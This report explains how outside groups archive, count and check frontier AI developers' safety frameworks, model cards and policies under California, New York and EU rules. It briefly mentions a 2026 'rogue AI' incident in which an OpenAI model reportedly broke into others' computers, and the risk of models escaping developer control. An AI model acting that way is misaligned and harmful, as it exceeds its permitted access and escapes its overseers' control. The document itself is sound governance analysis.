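# Tracking and counting the governance provisions of frontier AI developers

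## What AI developers publish about their own governance, and why others track it

Companies that build advanced AI models publish documents about how they intend to run them, including what they test for before a release, what customers may do with the model, and what happens to the text people type into it. A governance document is any published text in which a developer states rules for itself or its users. The documents that attract the most scrutiny come from frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outside groups now archive these documents, count their clauses, score them and compare them with what the companies do. For years the documents were almost the only public evidence of how a developer handled severe risks. Since January 2026, California has also been able to seek a penalty from a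 large developer that breaks its own published rules.

### The documents

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with biological weapons or the loss of human control over a system. The developer's staff write it, and it binds only that developer. California law requires the largest developers to review theirs at least once a year, but a developer may rewrite it at any time, as Anthropic did in 2026.

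A model card is a report that a developer publishes with a model, describing the model's tests, limits and safeguards. Longer ones are called system cards. Developers write a new card for each release and seldom change old ones much. A card mostly reports what the developer has already done, so it doesn't bind the developer as a promise would, but a false statement in it can still have legal consequences.

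Usage policies, by contrast, bind users, including businesses that build products on the model. The developer lists forbidden uses, such as writing malware, and can suspend the accounts of people who violate the policy. It revises the list on no fixed schedule, usually when a new product or a new kind of misuse appears. Terms of service are a contract that binds both the company and the customer, though the company drafts them and usually reserves the right to change them on notice. In a privacy policy, the company discloses what personal data it collects, how long it keeps the data and whether it trains models on them. That policy binds the company, and California's consumer privacy law requires an update at least every twelve months.

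All five contain provisions, the single clauses or passages that a tracker treats as separate units. Some provisions are commitments, in which the developer promises to do or not to do something. These vary widely, from deleting chat logs after thirty days to withholding a dangerous model.

### How a safety framework works

Most frameworks center on a promise that if a model turns out to have some dangerous capability, the developer will have a matching safeguard in place before going further. For example, a developer might promise to test whether each new model could help someone with an undergraduate degree in biology turn a known pathogen into a weapon. The ability to give that help is the capability threshold. If a model crosses it, the developer adds a filter that blocks requests of this kind. The developer also tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the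 trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the filter.

Suppose the testers find that the model has crossed the threshold and that the filter still lets through one in ten dangerous requests. Under the framework, the developer must hold back the release until the filter works. If it can't find a safeguard that works, it must stop developing the model.

One weakness of these frameworks is that someone has to judge whether the testers tried hard enough, whether the model crossed the threshold, and how good a filter must be. Unless the framework brings in outsiders, that person works for the company that wants to release the model. Vague wording is another weakness. A developer that promises "adequate" safeguards without defining "adequate" has said when it will act but little about what it will do.

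### From voluntary promise to legal duty

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to write one. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies run from Georgetown University, holds the text of their agreement as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, to explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and to say what they would do if a model exceeded them. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all.

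Two provisions of the Seoul text matter for checking on signatories: it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a company that changes its approach is to publish the change and its reasons. However, companies may withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The text sets no penalties and names no enforcement body. Each signatory was to publish a framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated frameworks during 2025 and noted that most risk management was still voluntary.

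Legislators then took up the idea. California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes how the successor bill, SB 53, narrowed to disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the act. New York followed in December with its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, then replaced much of it in March 2026 with wording close to California's, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The amended text is in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

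The European Union has a binding law, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of general-purpose models that take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train; the heavier duties start above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same companies, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
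| What they publish | A safety framework (large developers only) and a transparency report with each new model | The same | Under the Code, summaries of the framework and model report where these help to assess or reduce risk; the AI Office, the EU's regulator, gets the fuller versions |
| What counts as a violation | A missing or deficient document, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, an unreported incident, or failure to follow one's own framework | The same | Breach of the Act, for example failure to assess and reduce systemic risk; the Code carries no fine of its own |
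| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| Position in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since 2 August 2026, with older models to follow in 2027 |

In California, a large developer's framework must address ten topics, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the safeguards tied to them, the use of outside assessors, the protection of unreleased weights from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report before or alongside a new model, with basic facts such as the release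 date, languages and intended uses. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outsiders played. A model card containing this information is sufficient. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

The act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion of damage. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

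California lets companies decide how good their precautions must be. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), states that developers need only explain "whether and how they assess, mitigate, and manage catastrophic risks". The act's limited force comes from its requirement that large developers follow their own frameworks, which only the attorney general can sue to enforce. The requirement gives companies some reason to write vaguely, since a court can much more easily tell when a precise commitment has been broken.

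A penalty of one million dollars is less than 0.2 percent of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to owe it. Smaller frontier developers also have to publish a transparency report, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers. Under the European ceiling that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reported when enforcement began, a provider with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million.

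New York will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also write further rules, including rules on what companies must publish, so the differences between the two states may grow. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, and its law also requires yearly outside audits. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers there will not need a framework or an audit until January 2028. Cooley also reported that the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

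European compliance happens largely out of public view. Signatories of the Code write a framework before releasing a model and give the AI Office a report on the model before it goes on the market. The AI Office prefers dialogue to fines, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the office's first tool, adding that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code. If these dialogues fail, the office can demand access to a model, order the provider to reduce its risks, or have the model withdrawn from the market. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) says that in 2027 enforcement will extend to models that were already on sale. Outside trackers can therefore find more on the public record in California than in the EU, although the EU can impose much harsher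 penalties.

### Who uses the tracking

Regulators have the most formal need to track these documents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's arrangement as one in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check the claims. Officials doing that checking want to know whether a document contains the required parts and whether the company acts on them. According to the paper, one choice California still faces is how detailed a framework has to be.

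A business that buys AI services wants to know whether the vendor will train on its data, how much notice it will get before the terms change, and whether the vendor meets its European legal obligations. Investors look for legal exposure and signs that the company is well run. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that risk assessments and transparency reports are likely to become normal in procurement, fundraising and acquisitions, and that some investors already treat mature governance as a sign of stability. It also questions whether the reports will contain real information or become boilerplate, which is a reasonable concern for anyone who plans to count them.

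Journalists look for deleted sentences or missed deadlines, while researchers want comparable data, with the same question asked of every company over several years. Researchers sometimes also want to know where a clause came from. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wrote an outline of a framework and marked which parts derive from the European Code or the AI Act. These marks help readers separate what a company volunteered from what a regulator asked for.

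### Text, conduct and safety

A single score can make it hard to distinguish what a document contains, whether the company does it, and whether doing it makes the model safe. In the earlier example of the invented developer, anyone can read the framework and find the promise of a biology filter. Finding out whether the company switched the filter on before release takes other evidence, such as test records, release dates or an employee's account. Someone has to attack the filter to find out whether it stops a determined person. The company might keep its promise and still have built a bad filter or set the threshold in the wrong place.

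How much a developer promises, whether it keeps its promises, and how hard its models are to misuse can vary independently. For example, one company might publish a thin framework and follow all of it, while a rival promises much more and breaks some of its commitments. The rival would look better on a count of commitments but worse on a count of breaches, and neither count would measure whose model is harder to misuse.

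Laws differ in how directly they address safety. SB 53 mostly covers what developers write and do. New York's original act banned deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the legislature removed the ban in the 2026 amendments. The European AI Office comes closest to judging whether a model is safe, because it can examine the model itself.

Complying with an AI safety law does not guarantee safety, as a 2026 incident shows. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 did not cover a hacking incident involving OpenAI, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the act, considered the gap a mistake. Under the act's definitions, loss of control over a model counts in itself as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer may have nothing to report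 if its model breaks into someone else's computers without hurting anyone.

Trackers take four approaches to these documents. In provision counting, a tracker archives every governance document it can find, splits each into provisions and reports the total. In a presence check, a tracker marks each element on a fixed list as present or absent in a document or disclosure. In a graded rating, reviewers score how fully a company or document meets each criterion and usually combine the scores in a weighted average. In breach tracking, a tracker compares a developer's actions with the commitments in its own document.

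## The case for archiving every document and counting every provision

Anyone who wants to hold a developer to its own rules needs the exact wording and the dates it applied. Developers publish their governance documents on their own websites, where they can replace a page at any time, and the old text usually disappears. Supporters of archiving argue that someone outside the company must store every version before anyone starts scoring. A reviewer who grades a safety framework in March can't show in June what the company has changed unless someone kept the March text. Provision counting extends the idea to every kind of governance document, from safety frameworks to refund rules, and lets readers search and compare individual clauses.

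### What OpenAI's changelog left out

A revision of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, shows why the old text matters. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities in "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", with no safeguards switched on. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to a narrow task. A model that gives mediocre answers about virology might give much better ones after training on virology papers, so testing the ordinary model can understate what a determined group could get out of it. OpenAI gave much the same reason, saying it wanted to test the worst case it knew of.

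OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* on 15 April 2025. Under this version, testers use the most capable settings, a variant of the model that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps). The testing rules mention fine-tuning only as an example of how to match a test to the access outsiders will have: "doing finetuning if the weights will be released". The framework no longer promises to test fine-tuned versions of models whose weights stay inside the company.

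The new version includes a twelve-item changelog, in which OpenAI acknowledged some cuts. It had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework and had given safety drills a lower priority. In the sixth item, on testing methods, OpenAI described the revision as providing "more detail". Neither that item nor the company's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions the narrower promise on fine-tuning. However, OpenAI introduced the list as "key changes" and never claimed that it was complete.

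Readers who compared the two versions noticed within a day. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping the tests of fine-tuned models, though he was glad overall that OpenAI had updated the document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned readers not to rely on the changelog and pointed to another removal that it leaves out. In 2023 OpenAI had promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", catastrophic risks that nobody has identified yet, but the 2025 version no longer mentions them.

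People can disagree about whether the fine-tuning change made OpenAI's testing worse. A defender could argue that a model that never refuses and has the best tools is close to the worst case, as long as outsiders can't fine-tune it. But nobody could have this debate without the 2023 text.

California's rule that companies must justify material changes only partly fills this gap. The company still judges first which changes are material, and the rule doesn't require it to mark every deleted sentence. The need for old copies will recur. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework again.

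### METR's free index

METR, the testing nonprofit, runs a simple, free public archive. Its *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from v1.0 to v3.4. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that revisions have become more frequent. Anthropic published four versions in the policy's first twenty months, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

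METR does the same for other developers. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, along with companies that draw less attention, such as South Korea's Naver and the United Arab Emirates' G42. The index doesn't score policies or count clauses. METR says that listing a document doesn't mean endorsing it, and that it hopes to make "dialogue, comparison, and critique" easier.

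Each entry in METR's index is a whole document that the company itself presented as a version, so readers can compare versions without first deciding what counts as one. But the index will miss any change that a company makes without issuing a new version number, and it leaves out usage policies, terms of service and privacy policies.

OpenAI's handling of persuasion risk shows why those other documents matter. When OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, it said it would address the risk through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and through its ban on using its tools for political campaigning. Someone who tracks only safety frameworks would see the removal but never learn whether the replacement rules stayed in place. Rules for new products can also appear outside safety frameworks. In September 2026, OpenAI added a section to its service terms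 that makes users responsible for what its autonomous agents do on their behalf. An index of safety frameworks would miss this rule about the conduct of AI systems because it is in a contract.

### How ConductAtlas turns a web page into a count

ConductAtlas is a commercial service that archives documents of all these kinds from hundreds of companies. According to ConductAtlas' *Pricing*, reading the archive is free. Subscribers pay $4.99 a month for alerts about up to twenty companies, or $19.99 for unlimited alerts, analysis of the regulatory consequences and data exports. The service is mainly meant for online sellers, software developers and compliance staff, who need to know when a supplier changes its terms. ConductAtlas' *How the archive is captured and verified* describes the method, and a change to OpenAI's safety page in August 2026 shows how it works.

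Once a day, software fetches each document, using an automated browser for pages that load fully only when a browser runs their code. It then computes a SHA-256 hash, a string of 64 characters that identifies the content. The same content always produces the same hash, and two texts that differ by even a comma will practically never share one. If the hash matches the one on record, the software records the check and stores no new version. For OpenAI's safety page, the hash on record came from a capture on 2 June and began with 1ad18787. On 19 August, the page's hash began with e3ad32c8.

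A new hash proves only that something on the page changed, and that could be a rotating banner. The software compares the old and new text sentence by sentence and is supposed to discard differences that have nothing to do with policy. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) records three added sentences and four modified ones. OpenAI had rearranged the page and replaced links to older articles with newer ones, and ConductAtlas saved the result as a new version. Each saved version holds the raw page, its hash, the time of capture, the web address and the server's response headers. The service also links to a copy in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, if one exists.

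The remaining steps require interpretation. The service splits the document into provisions, which it defines as clauses or sections that create "rights, obligations, or limitations", and sorts each into one of 20 types, such as data sharing or refunds. It then rates each provision's severity as high, medium or low, based on what rights users give up, whether they can opt out, how many people the clause affects, how much money is at stake and how much discretion the company keeps. Finally, it attaches confidence labels that show whether the classification rests on explicit words or on inference from context, and how ambiguous the clause is.

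The archive relies on hashing and text comparison, which need no language model, but much of what ConductAtlas adds to it depends on a model's judgment. Anthropic's Claude models produce the severity ratings, and ConductAtlas describes the sorting and the confidence labels as AI-assisted too. For the splitting, it says only that it parses each document. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the archive. ConductAtlas states that no company it tracks pays for coverage or has editorial control, but a cautious reader might still want a second model's labels on Anthropic's documents.

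ConductAtlas's filter doesn't catch every trivial change. On a single day in August, it logged changes to OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 system cards and its Frontier Governance Framework, but each time OpenAI had only swapped links to other articles. A subscriber who counted these entries would think OpenAI had revised three safety documents in a day. An alert service loses more customers by missing a real change than by reporting a trivial one, so it will probably always report some trivial changes.

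In May 2026 ConductAtlas also recorded that OpenAI had removed three sentences from the same safety page, and judged the change to be editorial. Readers can check that judgement by comparing the archived versions. OpenAI's own changelog did not allow this kind of check in 2025.

In October 2026 ConductAtlas' archive covered 343 platforms, the service's word for the companies and products it follows, with 789 documents and 53,624 provisions, or about 68 provisions per document. Its section on AI, the *AI governance observatory*, covered 59 platforms and 9,467 provisions. These platforms included the robot maker Boston Dynamics and the music generator Suno as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's count was zero because monitoring was still pending. The total of 9,467 is therefore a poor guide to how much frontier developers have promised about severe risks.

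### What the 20 types were made for

ConductAtlas designed its provision types for the contracts that companies make with customers. Its *Cross-platform comparison* describes sixteen types, and the method page adds arbitration and limits on liability. The largest type is privacy rights, with 4,686 provisions, followed by data sharing and acceptable use. The five types that deal with personal data hold 17,033 provisions, almost a third of the total. The scheme suits many readers. Someone who sells through several online marketplaces can compare their refund rules, and a company choosing an AI vendor can compare how long each one keeps data.

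None of those types covers capability thresholds, tests for dangerous capabilities or the protection of model weights. The closest in name, AI decision-making, is for algorithms that rank content or suspend accounts. The severity scale also focuses on users, because it measures how much a clause disadvantages them. A promise to withhold a dangerous model doesn't disadvantage users, and the people it protects may never have opened an account.

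Safety provisions are still filed, but in odd categories. In mid-2026 ConductAtlas's category for restricted or prohibited content included OpenAI's finding that its model GPT-5-Thinking had "High" capability in biology and chemistry, OpenAI's term for an ability that significantly increases an existing route to severe harm. The same category included Delta Air Lines' rule that passengers can't spend meal vouchers on board. The page listed the category's size as 1,730 platforms when the service monitored only 352, evidently because the number of provisions had been printed under the wrong heading. The severity labels did little to sort the provisions either. ConductAtlas rated 1,337 of the 1,730 "high", including many routine notices that a service isn't meant for young children.

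### Two records from Anthropic's policy

Two entries that ConductAtlas files under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy show what this does to a safety framework. The first, *Self-Reported RSP Compliance Gaps* (2026), quotes a passage in which Anthropic reviewed its compliance with the policy and admitted to "a small number of instances" where it fell short. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests had left out basic methods for getting a model's best performance, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best. In one area, Anthropic hadn't designed the tests to establish the safety margin that the earlier policy mentioned for models trained with up to six times as much computing.

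This information would be useful in a tracker of broken commitments, but it describes the past and creates no right, obligation or limitation. It therefore doesn't meet ConductAtlas' own definition of a provision, yet it adds one to the total. A developer that admits more failures would end up with a higher provision count. The record's "high confidence" label refers to how clearly Anthropic worded the passage, not to whether the passage belongs in the count. According to a note on the record, a model generated the analysis and no person read it.

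The second entry, ConductAtlas' *Classifier Regular Update Requirement* (2026), records a real commitment by Anthropic to keep updating its classifiers, the programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The updates draw on data from monitoring, incident response and a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. ConductAtlas marks this clause as "common", gives a figure of 139 out of 343 platforms, and shows clauses from three other services for comparison. The video generator Kling AI says it may scan users' content for fraud and illegal material. The personal finance company Credit Karma reserves the right to delete posts in its community section for any reason and without notice. The chatbot service Character.AI describes its content filters and human moderators.

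None of the three commits to updating a safety classifier. Anthropic took on a duty, whereas Credit Karma's clause says the company "may, but is not obligated to" review what people post.

The figure of 139 is the number of platforms with provisions that ConductAtlas files under content moderation. The category holds 321 provisions, and each one appears to carry the same number. In ConductAtlas' *Automated and Human Content Moderation Applied*, 139 also appears beside an ordinary sentence from OpenAI about using automated systems and human reviewers to find content that breaks its terms. A reader who took the label at face value would believe that two in five companies had promised what Anthropic promised, but the records can't show how many actually have.

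It is also unclear which document ConductAtlas captured. Both records name it as the Responsible Scaling Policy and give "Aug. 14, 2026" as the date printed in its latest version, but the last version listed in Anthropic's changelog, v3.4, dates from 8 July. Anthropic also keeps a web page about the policy, Anthropic (2026), with its own "last updated" line and dated notes on each revision. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) already referred readers to a separate updates page for supplementary information. The admission of shortfalls reads like one of Anthropic's dated revision notes. It refers to "the previous policy" and mentions a safety margin from the first version, which Anthropic replaced in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

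ConductAtlas almost certainly captured the page about the policy rather than the policy itself. This could matter in California, where a large developer has to follow its published framework, because a court might treat a sentence in the framework differently from one in a news item about it.

Both excerpts come from a capture on 11 July 2026. On 5 October ConductAtlas confirmed that the quoted words appear in that capture, which helps guard against a language model inventing a quotation. It then captured a newer version on 21 October but didn't check either clause against it, as it discloses in its records. Anthropic may since have changed or deleted both passages, but they remain in an archive whose headline figure looks like a count of current rules.

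### What the archive can prove

ConductAtlas says it is a young project with uneven coverage, and that its analysis is more reliable for companies that operate under US law. It also warns that its AI-assisted classification makes errors, especially with new kinds of provision. Safety frameworks are the sort of unusual document it warns about. The service invites corrections and says it logs them publicly, along with the original classification and the reason for the change. Each record also links to the source page. Those links and warnings made it possible to find most of the defects described here, and many published rankings give readers far less information for checking them.

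Disclosure doesn't correct the records, though. A corrections log depends on someone noticing an error and reporting it. There are more than 53,000 provisions, and no human reads the analysis of many of them, so most mistakes will probably remain uncorrected. Mistakes in safety documents may last longest, because the paying customers mainly care about privacy, fees and account rules.

The archived text is much stronger evidence than the labels. If a developer denies that its usage policy ever banned a certain use, a stored copy with a capture time can show that the ban was online on a particular day, and two copies can show that it was removed between two dates. The hash gives some protection against tampering because it shows that a file is identical to the one that produced the hash, but an organization that holds both could replace them together. An independent copy in the Wayback Machine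 addresses that problem. Checking the archived file against that copy takes some care because the Anthropic records give a hash of the extracted text, so anyone repeating the calculation would have to extract the text in exactly the same way, including the spacing.

Capture dates also need careful reading, because a text may be much older than its capture. The admission in the first Anthropic record entered the archive in July 2026, nearly two years after Anthropic replaced the policy it concerns. The archive seems to reach back only to April 2026, the date on its lowest-numbered records, which is a year too late to catch OpenAI's fine-tuning edit. Checking that edit requires the 2023 text in AGORA, the Georgetown archive. AGORA reformats documents as plain text and may omit tables and footnotes, so it is fine for reading a promise but less suitable for proving the exact state of a page.

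A regulator with legal powers can demand the original files from the company. Outside archives matter most to people who cannot, such as journalists, researchers, and customers in a dispute with a supplier.

### What the total measures

The best argument for a large provision count is that it shows how much text the index covers. A person would need weeks to read 789 documents, but software that has cut them into 53,624 labelled pieces can find every arbitration clause in seconds. The count is informative as a description of a search tool, but misleading when read as a measure of how much governance exists or how much any company has promised.

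In the spring of 2026, ConductAtlas' *Provision Registry* held 12,505 provisions from 299 platforms. By mid-June, ConductAtlas' *Governance Monitoring* listed more than 13,245 on at least 343 platforms. A later copy of the list, ConductAtlas' *Provision registry*, showed 58,925. This roughly fourfold increase evidently came from a new round of extraction rather than a matching growth in companies' rules, since nearly all the entries displayed in that copy had a "first tracked" date of 10 July.

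The new round divided the text into smaller entries, which did not change the rights of the companies or their customers. In the spring, a typical entry covered a company's whole arrangement for arbitration, including the ban on class actions. After July, single sentences had their own entries, such as one for the law that governs an arbitration and another for the city where it takes place. The streaming service Paramount+ had several entries for its rules on gift cards.

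Duplicates also inflate the figure. The spring registry listed the arbitration clause of Robinhood, a stockbroker, under three record numbers. ConductAtlas' *Provision registry*, a still later copy with 53,306 entries, counts the same sentence about the Federal Arbitration Act once for Comcast and once for Xfinity, a Comcast brand. The number of entries fell by more than 5,000 between the two later copies, which may mean that ConductAtlas had removed some duplicates, although the Comcast and Xfinity entries were still there.

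A developer's drafting style can also change the count, as the software's settings can. If Anthropic split one sentence listing three safeguards into three sentences, its count could rise by two while its obligations stayed the same. If it replaced ten vague sentences with one firm promise to stop training above a certain threshold, the count would fall.

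## The case for checking documents against a fixed list

A presence check avoids the main problem with provision counts because the checker chooses the questions before marking the documents. For example, a safety framework that says when the developer will stop training a dangerous model gets a yes on that question, whether it uses one sentence or ten. Supporters of fixed lists argue, with good reason, that a count is meaningful only if every company faces the same questions. But the checker still has to decide what deserves a yes, and published checks use very different standards.

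### Counting published frameworks

The shortest list has one item, which is whether the company has published a safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had done so as of December 2025. Four more companies had joined the original sixteen Seoul signatories by then, so by that count eight of the twenty had not published one. Yet METR names only six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two are IBM, which summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung, which published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes them in neither group, so its list of six non-publishers is consistent with a tally of twelve out of twenty.

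Ten of the original sixteen signatories had published frameworks. Of the four that signed later, Nvidia and Magic (a developer of coding models) had published frameworks, while 01.AI and MiniMax had not.

Other counts also reach twelve, though not always by the same rule. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which the nonprofit SaferAI grades frameworks by percentage, covers twelve developers. The International AI Safety Report counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework during 2025. A company that published one in 2024 and did not update it in 2025 would be excluded from that count but included in METR's.

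METR's figure is now a year old. California now requires large developers to publish a framework, so having one no longer shows that a company did more than it had to. In Europe, a company may have filed its framework with the AI Office without publishing it, and a list of public documents could wrongly show that company as having none. The documents behind the twelve have changed too. METR's analysis used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR now lists version 3.4.

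### A stricter test of the same promise

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, checked more than whether a document existed. Its Seoul Commitment Tracker graded the original sixteen signatories in February 2025, just after the publication deadline. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. The tracker counted the pledge as fulfilled only if a company had publicly met every component. Ten of the sixteen, including Mistral, xAI and Meta, did not meet that standard.

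Meta published a framework shortly before the deadline, so it passes the one-item check but fails the tracker's. The Midas Project counted ten of sixteen companies as falling short of the pledge, while METR's list, ten months later, shows that ten of sixteen had published the promised framework. Both counts can be accurate, because much of the difference comes from the criteria used.

The stricter test makes sense because some early frameworks gave developers a lot of room not to follow them, and a checker who accepts any document with the right title would still give those developers full credit. Meta promised to protect its most dangerous models from theft only as far as was technically feasible and "commercially practicable". Google wrote that it might not adopt its own protocols unless other developers adopted similar ones.

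The Midas Project also complained that risk thresholds were vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The letter grades combine this judgement of quality with the simpler question of whether a company delivered the parts it had promised. Someone who sees only a D can't tell whether the company left out a component or wrote all of them badly.

### METR's nine elements

METR checks the contents of the twelve policies against a list of nine elements, recording which policies contain each element without grading them.

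| Element | What METR looks for | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Levels of capability that would pose severe risk and require new safeguards | 9 | Naver, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Model weight security | Measures to keep unauthorized people away from the weights | 11 | Naver |
| Deployment mitigations | Limits on access or on the model itself that prevent dangerous use | 12 | None |
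| Halting deployment | A commitment to stop deploying if dangerous capabilities arrive before safeguards | 9 | Magic, Cohere, Nvidia |
| Halting development | The same commitment for developing the model | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Full capability elicitation | An intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
| Timing of evaluations | Concrete timelines for when and how often to test | 9 | Cohere, xAI, Nvidia |
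| Accountability | An intention to set up internal and external oversight | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy | An intention to revise the policy periodically | 12 | None |

METR explains each element in a sentence or two and quotes passages from the policies, so readers can see the kind of text that counted as "present". Some definitions are easy to meet. For accountability, an intention is enough, which may be why all twelve companies pass.

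A yes-or-no checklist marks both OpenAI and xAI "present" for capability thresholds, which hides two differences between their policies. METR quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as saying "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold until" the company has sufficiently minimized the risks. The passage from xAI says that its framework outlines "quantitative thresholds, metrics, and procedures that xAI may utilize". OpenAI commits to a rule about what happens once a model reaches the threshold, while xAI's quoted sentence leaves it free not to use its thresholds at all. However, METR also notes that xAI relies on quantitative benchmarks more than most companies, and a number is easier to check than whether risks have been "sufficiently" minimized.

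Six companies have all nine elements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. The table can't rank them, and it doesn't show most of the ways their policies might get worse. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models, but it still described how it would draw out a model's full capabilities, and METR marks that element present for the narrower version. The table is better for identifying policies that lack some of the elements. Readers can quickly see that Cohere's policy has four of the nine and no conditions for halting anything. METR cautions, though, that Cohere and Nvidia emphasize risks in particular fields of use and don't focus solely on catastrophes.

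The halting row is probably the most out of date. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported in July that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades developers on safety, thought Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near danger thresholds. All four are among the eight companies marked "present" for halting development. A recount would remove the mark from any company that had dropped the commitment, but not from one that had only weakened it.

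METR also chose its list after seeing some of the policies. In August 2024 it drew up the elements from what the first three policies had in common, and it then applied them to the companies that followed. The early policies were therefore bound to do well, and a safeguard that none of them mentioned had little chance of becoming an element. This is reasonable for a document meant to describe common practice, but it becomes a problem when readers treat nine out of nine as a sign that a policy is complete.

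### Thirty questions from a White House pledge

A list has more authority if the companies have already agreed to the items on it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, built their list from eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to red-team their models (attack them to find weaknesses), share information about risks, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-made audio and images, publish reports on their models, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as cancer and climate change.

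These commitments are too broad to judge with a yes or no, so the researchers broke them into thirty indicators, between two and seven per commitment, each taken from the wording of the pledge. Applying them to sixteen companies required 480 judgements. For each one, the researchers searched company documents by hand, with additional searches using the AI search service Perplexity, and accepted only information that the company itself had released by 31 December 2024. Where an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR had checked whether a document contains a promise, whereas Wang and colleagues looked for public evidence that a company had kept its promises.

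OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, or 83 percent. Anthropic had 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple came last with four points, or 13 percent. The average in the results is 53.3 percent, although Wang and colleagues give it as 54 percent in the abstract of the conference version and 52 percent in the summary on the conference's website. The scores describe what companies had disclosed about models they have since replaced, so they are out of date for a buyer or regulator in December 2026.

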